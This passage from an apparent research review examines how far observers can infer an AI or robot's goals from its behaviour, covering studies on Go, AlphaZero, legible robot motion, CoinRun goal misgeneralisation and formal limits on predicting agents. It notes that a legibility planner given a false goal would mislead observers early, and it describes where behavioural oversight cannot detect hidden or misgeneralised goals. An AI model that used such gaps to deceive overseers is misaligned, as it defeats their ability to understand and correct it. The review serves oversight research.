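The novice could use a second strong program, such as an ordinary chess engine, to find what a player trying to win would have done in each position, then look for a pattern in the moves where the program with the hidden goal played worse. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) similarly used a Go program to study a 13-year-old professional who had confessed to using AI advice in an online match. The study measured how much each of her moves reduced her chance of winning compared with the program's choice. The average loss was 1.02 percentage points in the match where she cheated and 2.35 in her other 51 matches.

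That comparison worked because the researchers knew what kind of help to look for. The novice could use an engine to see that the secretive program had passed up wins, but would still have to notice that each of those wins would have required giving up its queen. And if a program played to win in a hundred games and then aimed for a draw in the next, the record of the first hundred would not show that it was going to do so.

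### What players learned by watching

Professional Go players studied AlphaGo's games closely, but seeing its moves seems to have taught them little. Shin and colleagues analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. Their opening moves barely improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee, then improved markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. Players could then see a superhuman program's rating of any move and the continuation it had calculated.

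Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve over the same period. This suggests that the other players did not improve just because they had had time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, although those in the military may also have had less time to practise. Memorising the programs' openings does not seem to explain all of the improvement either. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point a game can develop in far too many ways to memorise.

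Shin and colleagues attribute the improvement to seeing the program's reasoning. Players could also try out their own moves and see why the program preferred another, which may have mattered just as much. AlphaGo's published games showed the moves it chose, whereas Leela Zero also showed players the moves it rejected, which are part of the evidence used in inverse planning.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

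Schut and colleagues studied whether people could learn ideas that AlphaZero had developed and human players had not. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, came out in October 2023, and *PNAS* published the study in March 2025.

The researchers had white-box access to AlphaZero, meaning that they could see its internal computations as well as its moves. When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers, and a search explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for the simplest vector v that satisfied

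v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its state at the same step of a worse line. A vector that meets this condition picks out something that is more present when AlphaZero plays the line it prefers. With the inequality reversed, the method finds things AlphaZero is trying to avoid.

Most of the vectors were not useful for teaching. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games. By these figures, fewer than 2 in every 100 concepts passed both filters.

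Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human test. Each solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
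|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. (The published paper lists the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, but the scores in it differ by 9.) Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

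Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were few players. They also note that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have helped to rule out the first explanation, and a group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to rule out the second. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

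The grandmasters never saw AlphaZero's internals. They learned from moves and continuations, as the Go professionals did, but the researchers had used those internals to choose examples that belonged together. Even so, the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. They describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and concede that it may not be clear what two of their other puzzles have in common.

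People can more easily recognise some of what these programs know. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones.

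The AlphaZero study shows that strong players can probably learn some superhuman strategy when researchers use the program's internals to select the lessons. The grandmasters learned how AlphaZero wins, but they already knew that its goal was to win, so the study did not test whether the same method could reveal a hidden goal.

### Checking a result without following the route

People can sometimes confirm that a stronger actor has achieved a stated goal without understanding how it did so. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof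 the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports complete machine checks that found no errors. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, dated a day later, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen steps that it did not prove.

The checkers knew what the proof had to establish, because experts had already written the hypothesis in Lean and vetted the wording. They did not have to work out what Claude was trying to do, or trust that the files contained nothing but a proof. They ran the final checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

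## People watching robots and learning agents

Researchers who train an agent by reinforcement learning write its reward, a score that the agent learns to increase by trial and error. They can hide the reward from observers, ask them what the agent is trying to do, and compare their answers with the reward. The agents in these experiments mostly move around a small grid or reach for objects, which the observers could easily do themselves, so any mistakes the observers make are not due to a large capability gap.

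### Goals that are not in the reward

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked nine people to think aloud while they watched videos of an agent learning FrozenLake. In this game, a character must cross a grid of ice to reach an exit while avoiding holes. The observers made 264 separate statements, including 23 about the agent's goals, 36 about what it knew and 50 about how it made decisions.

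Some of the goals that observers inferred were not in the reward. For example, they inferred that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but the reward did not include safety. The agent had to avoid the holes to reach the exit, because falling into one ends the attempt. The observers mistook this part of its plan for a goal. They would have discovered this mistake only if a riskier route had earned more reward.

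The experiment may have encouraged people to read too much into the agent, because it looked like a little person and one of the questions was what was going on in its brain. Hilpert and colleagues therefore used robots in a second experiment, with 34 people. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table towards a patient. After each of six videos, participants described the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, which gave 816 answers.

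This time the researchers told participants the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand, but people still added goals. One wrote that the arm wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient", although the arm's reward depended only on how close the box was to the target and whether the box got there. Others said the cleaning robot wanted to clean efficiently, which treats efficiency as a goal rather than an assumption about how the robot pursues its goal.

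Hilpert and colleagues did not mark the answers right or wrong, so the study cannot show how often people add goals. The second experiment also cannot show whether people would have found the real goals by themselves. But participants judged the robots' progress well. They thought the cleaning robot was learning faster than the arm early on and slower later, which matched the rewards the two robots were earning.

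### Predicting a robot from a few demonstrations

A stricter test is whether people can use what they have inferred to predict what a robot will do somewhere new. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this test to 216 people. Inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse planning, means working out a reward from behaviour. The researchers told participants which features affected the robot's reward, but not how much each counted.

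In one of the three tasks, a robot delivers a package and loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud. Suppose it first takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. An observer can infer that mud costs the robot at least as much as two steps, and may expect it to avoid mud every time. On the next map, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. The observer now knows that mud costs between two and four steps. (In the experiment, coloured shapes stood in for mud and the other features, so participants couldn't rely on knowing that mud is unpleasant.)

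The second demonstration is useful because it contradicts what the observer probably expected. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that estimates what a learner believes after each demonstration, predicts the path the learner would expect next, and picks the demonstration that should teach them most. They compared it with an older method that ignores the learner's expectations and considers only paths that differ from the robot's by a single action.

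Participants then drew the path they thought the robot would take on new maps. They were right in 86 per cent of easy tests, 71 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones. A test counted as hard if only a few of the rewards a learner might still think possible led to the correct path. People were less confident on the harder tests, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

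The new demonstrations raised the success rate on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent but lowered it on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent. Overall, they made no reliable difference, and people found them more tiring. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected.

A participant could understand the robot's goal and still predict its path wrongly. For example, they could know the exact penalty for crossing mud but fail to find the best path on a complicated map. The researchers had also told participants everything that counted toward the robot's goal, an advantage that observers of a stronger mind may not have.

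Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, had more success by testing people during the lesson and using their answers to choose the next demonstrations. This reduced the regret in people's predictions by 43 per cent compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward the robot would lose by following the path a person predicted instead of the best one, so small mistakes count less than large ones.

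### Paths that show the goal early

A robot can also make its goal easier to infer while doing its job. If it reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, the most efficient movement is nearly the same for both, so someone watching can't tell which cup it is reaching for until late in the movement. A legible action is chosen to show an observer the goal. For example, the robot could swing its arm wide to the right to show that it is reaching for the cup on the right.

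Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, distinguish legible movement from predictable movement. Predictable movement is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, which is usually the most efficient path. They score the legibility of a path as

Legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

where g* is the robot's real goal and P(g* | path up to time t) is the probability an observer would give it after watching that much of the path. The weight f(t) is larger early on, for example equal to the time remaining, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal soon. The probability comes from the same calculation as in the corridor example, with β = 1.

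Suppose a robot is fetching something from shelf B, and an observer thinks it is equally likely to be heading for shelf A or shelf B. A central aisle runs for eight steps and then forks, with A two steps to the left and B two steps to the right. A separate aisle on the right leads to B in twelve steps. The robot could also reach A this way, by going past B and across the fork, but that would take sixteen steps.

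If the robot takes the central aisle, the observer gives B a probability of 0.5 for eight steps, rising to 0.88 only when the robot turns right. If it takes the right-hand aisle, the observer learns nothing from the first step, because the robot could still turn back and lose the same two steps whichever shelf it wanted. By the third step, the robot has wasted two steps if it wants B and at least six if it wants A. The odds for B are then exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the observer gives B a probability of 0.98. With each step weighted by the number of steps left, including that one, the central aisle has a legibility of 0.52 and the right-hand aisle 0.89, though the right-hand route is two steps longer.

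Dragan and Srinivasa also found that, in some cases, lengthening a detour kept raising the formula's score without limit, so they capped how inefficient a path could be. They then tested seven versions of a path, from perfectly direct to very exaggerated, in an online study with 297 usable responses. Participants stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the goal. Moderate exaggeration helped them identify it sooner, but exaggerating beyond a certain point didn't help any further.

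In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers showed only the first half of the path. People who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was going to neither goal. This is a sensible reaction when behaviour looks wasteful for every listed goal, although here the robot was going to one of the two.

Legible movement also depends on what observers think is efficient for this particular robot. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) had 432 people watch a dot, a person or a two-armed robot called HERB reach for one of two objects. People recognised the goal somewhat sooner from legible paths than from direct ones, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 on a measure of speed and accuracy, where random guessing would score 2.5. *Effects of Robot Competency and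 Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later studies that also found legible movement better at conveying a robot's intent.

People expected the dot and the person to take the direct path, but they did not expect this of HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was too big to avoid knocking over the other object, another thought it could move only one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support. These people could not have agreed on which of HERB's movements were wasteful. A more capable actor with an unfamiliar body or unfamiliar tools would probably cause more disagreement of this kind.

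### A planner that models its observer

To act legibly, then, a robot needs a model of how its observer sees the situation. Persiani and Hellström (2026) build this requirement into the planner in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. They say the robot needs a second-order theory of mind, which is a representation of what the observer thinks the robot is trying to do. The robot plans with its own model of the world but scores each plan's legibility with its estimate of the observer's model.

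In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that are not on the commander's map. Its most efficient route avoids them, but on the commander's map this looks like a route to a different room. The robot therefore drives over some of the obstacles, which is less efficient but looks to the commander like a route to the correct room. If the actor in the corridor knew that the observer had never heard of the tunnel, it could similarly ignore the tunnel and walk left.

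Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains with simulated observers. With no penalty on length, the most legible plans they found scored on average 54 per cent higher for legibility than the shortest plans, but were about twice as long. In some domains they were three to six times as long, because the planner could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. A small penalty on length reduced the average gain in legibility to 16 per cent and the extra length to 36 per cent.

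The simulated observers sometimes missed part of what the robot did. In a logistics domain, the best plan was about three times as legible as the shortest one when the observer saw everything, but only 15 per cent more legible when the observer missed 80 per cent of the details. In another domain, the gain was slightly larger when the observer missed more. No people took part, so we don't know whether these scores match what a person would understand.

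The method also assumes that every plan the robot makes has exactly one valid description in the observer's model. The observer can therefore know less than the robot, but must have the concepts to describe each of the robot's plans. Persiani and Hellström suggest that a robot might have to explain itself if the two models differ too much, but they don't address that problem.

Legible action relies on the actor to make its goal clear, which leaves less work for the observer. This is promising for a large capability gap, because the stronger party can model the weaker one better than the weaker can model the stronger. But it works only if the stronger party is willing to be understood. A planner that put a false goal into the legibility formula would get a path that misleads the observer as early as possible. An observer therefore can't tell from the movement alone whether a robot that seems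 to be making its goal obvious is being helpful or deceptive. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses related mathematics to plan movements that are clear to some observers and unclear to others.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers know what they have rewarded, but the agent may learn to pursue something else. The best-known example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end.

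The agent became good at reaching the coin, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still get past obstacles, but it was pursuing a different goal from the one they had rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Until the coin moved, both goals produced the same behaviour, so even a much more capable observer could not have told them apart by watching.

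Moving the coin serves the same purpose as swapping the toys in Woodward's goal-switch test, and here the agent went to the old place. The overall score would not have made this obvious. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where its position was random. A simple program that always moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, just by running into it. Without that comparison, the agent's score might suggest that it was trying to get the coin and often failing. When Armstrong and colleagues watched the trained agent, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

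When the agent ran to the right, it might have been trying to go right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, so it seems to have learned to go right.

The agent's internal computations suggested a different goal. One part of the agent chose its actions, and another, called the critic, estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic alone would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Access to an agent's internal computations therefore helps only if the observer knows which part controls its behaviour.

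More varied training largely prevented the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the result, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere. In both cases, the researchers already suspected that position mattered, so they knew what to vary.

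People can't always tell in advance which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, as if the keys were the goal, although it could use only half of them.

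An agent that misses its target may also have no consistent goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to recognise this on a small grid. They compared how well an agent's path fit the explanation that it was heading efficiently for some square with how well it fit the explanation that the agent was following fixed rules about what to do in front of a wall or an empty square. For paths that led reliably to the wrong square, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. For paths from an agent that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where the possible goals are also hard to specify.

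Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places and no reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidates for what the original reward had been, either reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. In their design, a person looks at a picture illustrating each candidate and picks the right one. With that single answer and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The person did not need to work out the agent's goal from its movements, but the choice would have been of little use if the algorithm had not included the coin.

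## What behaviour leaves undetermined, for any observer and for a weaker one

An observer can get a goal wrong because the behaviour fits several goals, which is a limit of the evidence, or because the observer can't work out which goal it fits, which is a limit of the observer. Until the coin moved in CoinRun, nobody could have told from the agent's behaviour whether it was after the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The observer in the corridor would have avoided its mistake if it had known about the tunnel. An observer can overcome its own limits by gaining the planning ability, knowledge or concepts it lacks, but even unlimited intelligence would not overcome a limit of the evidence.

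An overseer who confuses the limits of the evidence with the limits of the observer will choose the wrong remedy. Overcoming the limits of the evidence takes new situations, extra assumptions or a look inside the actor, not a smarter monitor.

To find the limits of the evidence, researchers study identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible answer. They ask what an observer still wouldn't know if it had watched forever and could do any calculation.

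### Different rewards, same behaviour

Researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the actor might take. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out, for various kinds of data, which changes to a reward function an observer could never detect.

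One such change, potential shaping, adds a bonus for progress:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ is any score attached to situations, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one robot gets a reward for reaching a charger and loses 1 point per step. A second robot has the same reward, but also gains 2 points for each step closer to the charger and loses 2 for each step further away. If we ignore γ, every route from the same start to the charger earns the same total bonus, because each step back cancels a step forward. Both robots therefore take the same route. An observer can't tell which reward a robot has, but doesn't need to know this to predict what it will do, since potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best in any environment.

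Other changes to what an actor values leave its behaviour the same only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a machine gives out a red or a blue token with equal probability, and an actor chooses it over a guaranteed 4 points. The actor may value red tokens at 10 points and blue ones at 0, or the reverse, or both at 5. The machine is worth 5 points on average in all three cases, so the actor's choice doesn't distinguish them. Then someone adjusts the machine to give red nine times out of ten. It is now worth 9 points to an actor that wants red but only 1 to an actor that wants blue, which will take the guaranteed 4 points instead.

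Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the odds have changed in a new environment, we can choose any values for the actions, and some reward function will give them those values while still fitting all the earlier behaviour. The proof requires rewards to depend on an action's outcome, as they do with the tokens. An observer whose inferred reward function fits perfectly may therefore have learned nothing about what the actor will do in the new environment.

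A very capable actor can also reveal less than a mediocre one. An actor that never makes mistakes will choose 10 points over 9 as reliably as 10 over 0, so its choices show the order of its preferences but not their strength. Under the inverse-planning formula with β = 1, an actor picks an option that is 1 point worse about 27 per cent of the time, and one that is 10 points worse less than once in 20,000 choices. An observer with enough data could work out the strength of the preference from these error rates. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this works only if the observer knows exactly how the actor's error rate depends on the number of points lost. A perfect actor also avoids bad situations, so the observer never sees what it would do in them.

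Watching the actor in more than one environment removes much of this ambiguity. In the token example, a single choice after the adjustment would show whether the actor wants blue. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

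### One behaviour, many pairs of planner and reward

These results assume that the observer knows how the actor turns its goal into actions. Without that knowledge, the goal is much more ambiguous. A chess player who loses every game may be a weak player trying to win or a skilled one trying to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an actor as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the actor's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to split it into the two parts. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. At least three explanations always fit:

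- The actor has no preferences and follows fixed rules that happen to produce this behaviour.
- The actor wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The actor wants to avoid doing what it does, and always picks the worst option available.

The observer can also reverse both halves of any sensible explanation, so that an actor good at pursuing a goal becomes one equally bad at pursuing the opposite goal. Observing the actor in more environments doesn't help, because each of these explanations can fit its behaviour in all of them. This could be serious for someone who wants to help the actor, because whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the helper's regret at least half of the worst possible.

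Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting pair needs only a little extra code to compute the behaviour, and a little more to turn the behaviour into one of the three explanations. Each of the three is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both halves of a pair also adds almost no code.

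They then argue that the correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the actor's habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of the purchases would include the effect, but it would not show that the effect is a bias while paying more for nicer chocolate is a preference.

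This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. The behaviour is complicated, so even a very long correct explanation may be the shortest way to generate it. In that case the three odd explanations, which are built from the behaviour, would be slightly longer than the correct one. The argument also seems too strong, because it would apply to physics as well. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law stating that exactly this history happens, yet physicists have found better laws.

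Neither objection rules out the reversed explanation. A program that picks the worst option is as short as one that picks the best, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer a goal to its opposite. An observer who only wants to predict the actor can ignore the ambiguity, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The ambiguity matters to an observer who wants to give the actor what it wants, or to know what would happen if the actor became better at planning.

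### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People do judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One of them, the efficiency assumption, is that the actor is reasonably good at getting what it wants, which rules out the reversed explanation.

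In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) says that readers have taken the result both as irrelevant and as radical scepticism, and that it is neither. A few labelled examples of preferences and biases might be enough for an algorithm to learn the difference and then make sense of everything people have written about their own minds. But preferences and biases may be too entangled for a few examples to separate them. An algorithm that doesn't already know what a preference is would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour. Armstrong points out that making the algorithm smarter would not solve this. Even a superintelligence watching people would therefore face the same limit.

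In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how far such assumptions help. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

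Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how simulated actors plan, instead of assuming a particular bias. They assumed that an actor plans the same way in similar tasks. This alone isn't enough, because an actor that always does the opposite of what it wants is also consistent. They therefore also assumed either that the actor is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some of the tasks. Learning the actor's biases then gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

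Recent systems still rely on such assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goals from its path. The system assumes that the agent takes close to the shortest route. The paper notes that an agent that chose its route adversarially would break the link between intention and behaviour.

Assuming competence seems safer with a very capable actor than with a person. But we can call Deep Blue competent, and reject the idea that it was trying to lose and kept failing, only because we know it was built to win at chess. When an actor's goal is in dispute, so is its competence at pursuing that goal, and success at other tasks is only indirect evidence of that competence.

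### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Bennett's point that inferring an animal's desires requires knowing its beliefs, and vice versa, suggests fixing one in order to find the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on curing the patient. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. The observer varies how common the condition is, and the point at which the agent switches treatments reveals what it believes about their effects. Economists have similarly assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred from the direction of each serve how the player rated the chances.

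An overseer usually has less to go on, because it watches an AI system in one environment and has to predict what the system will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much such an observer can know. Their main results rest on three assumptions, which are generous to the observer:

- The AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and makes whichever decision that model predicts will score highest.
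- The AI is "grounded" in the environment where the observer watches it, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there.
- The observer has unlimited data about what follows each decision, including the score. It therefore knows the AI's goal, though not its model.

The AI is weakly predictable in the new environment if the observer can provably rule out at least one of its available decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

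Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at either level 0 or level 1, and the treatment doesn't change it. The observer knows how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment:

| Blood pressure and outcome | Under treatment A | Under treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, patient does well | 20% | 40% |
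| Level 1, patient does badly | 20% | 0% |
| Level 0, patient does well | 20% | 20% |
| Level 0, patient does badly | 40% | 40% |

Overall, 40 per cent of patients do well on A and 60 per cent on B. The AI knows this and wants patients to do well, so it prefers B. Now suppose the AI's patients are also taking a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

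For the 40 per cent of patients who would have been at level 1 anyway, the drug changes nothing. Half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients, do well on A, and all of them do well on B. The other 60 per cent would have been at level 0, and neither the AI nor the observer has seen what happens to such patients when a drug moves them to level 1. The AI's model may predict that all of them will do well, or none, and its predictions may differ between the two treatments.

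The AI may therefore expect anything from 20 to 80 per cent of patients to do well on A, and anything from 40 to 100 per cent on B. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two such expectations the preference gap. Its lowest possible values are

B minus A: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

A minus B: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

The observer could rule out A only by showing that the first gap is always above zero, and B only by showing the same for the second. Neither gap is always above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that reproduce the table exactly. In one, 20 per cent of patients taking the drug do well on A and 80 per cent on B. In the other, 80 per cent do well on A and 40 per cent on B.

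The data narrow the range of possible gaps, since without them both gaps could be as low as −1. Different data could determine which option the AI would choose. If 90 per cent of patients had started at level 1, and all of these had done well on B but only half had on A, then B would score at least 0.9 and A at most 0.55, so the AI would certainly choose B. An observer can predict most when the new environment resembles situations that were already common in the old one.

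The example also shows how an observer could misjudge the AI's goal. If the AI switched to treatment A for patients taking the drug, an observer who had seen it prefer B might conclude that it had stopped trying to help them. But the AI could still have the same goal and believe that A works better for these patients. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging an agent's pursuit of a goal relative to what the agent believes, not only to the facts.

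### Changes nobody specified, and more than one environment

In the example, the observer knows exactly what the second drug does. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only which part of the environment has changed, and not how, it can't rule out any decision, whatever behaviour it has seen. Every preference gap can then be as low as −1. The AI might expect a change that makes B useless or one that makes A useless, and its past behaviour doesn't show which.

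Partial information about the change can help. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients are at level 1, and both the AI and the observer know this figure but not the cause. For patients at level 1, the gap for B over A can't be lower than about −0.55, but the gap for A over B can still be −1, so the observer still can't exclude either treatment.

Seeing the AI in several environments also narrows the range, if the AI is grounded in all of them. Suppose the new environment will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20 per cent of patients in the first hospital had the right combination. The other 80 per cent are unknown, so the AI's estimate for each treatment could lie anywhere in a range 0.8 wide. A second hospital gives everyone that diet, and 40 per cent of its patients have the right blood pressure. Data from there would reduce the range to 0.6,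 because the second hospital already includes part of the change. Data from more patients at the first hospital would not reduce it.

An observer with unlimited data from an environment still cannot determine some of an AI's beliefs about it. A patient gets only one treatment, so nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the other. In the example, the AI could believe that B harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 20 per cent of patients, which is everyone at level 0 who would have done well on A. It can be even harder to establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if the outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer cannot tell from any amount of behaviour whether an AI believes its decisions meet this definition, or even come close to meeting it.

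### A goal that is only correlated with the score

So far the observer has known the AI's goal. But training can leave an AI with a goal that merely tends to go along with the score, as happened in CoinRun. Suppose the medical AI has its own measure of health. The observer knows only that when a patient does well on the official measure, the AI also counts this as a success with probability at least α. Bellot and colleagues show that the gaps then satisfy

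B minus A ≥ α × 0.4 − 1

A minus B ≥ α × 0.2 − 1

Patients who were at level 1 anyway and do well on B make up 40 per cent of the total. The AI must count at least a fraction α of them as successes, but it might count every patient on A as a success. At α = 0.9 the lower bounds are therefore −0.64 and −0.82, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the observer knew the goal. At α = 0 both are −1, and the observer can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do.

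Even α = 1 gives −0.6 for the first gap, not −0.4. Every official success would then also meet the AI's goal, but patients who do badly on the official measure might meet it too. To do better, the observer would also need to know how often the AI's goal is met when the official one is not, which an overseer who checks only that the system succeeds at its task will not learn.

Relaxing the other assumptions has similar effects. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the two bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI doesn't notice small differences between options, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a clear margin.

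### Must an observer plan as well as the actor?

The observers discussed so far could do any calculation. A real observer may fail even when the behaviour contains the answer. One way to find out whether the observer or the evidence is the limit is to improve the observer and see whether it does better. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) used neural networks to try to infer the beliefs and motivations of language-model agents from their decisions. Accuracy on beliefs levelled off at 24 per cent, and a network with 5.55 million parameters did worse than one with 1.79 million. This suggests that the evidence was the limit, but both networks were tiny by current standards and differed in design as well as size, so a much stronger observer might still do better.

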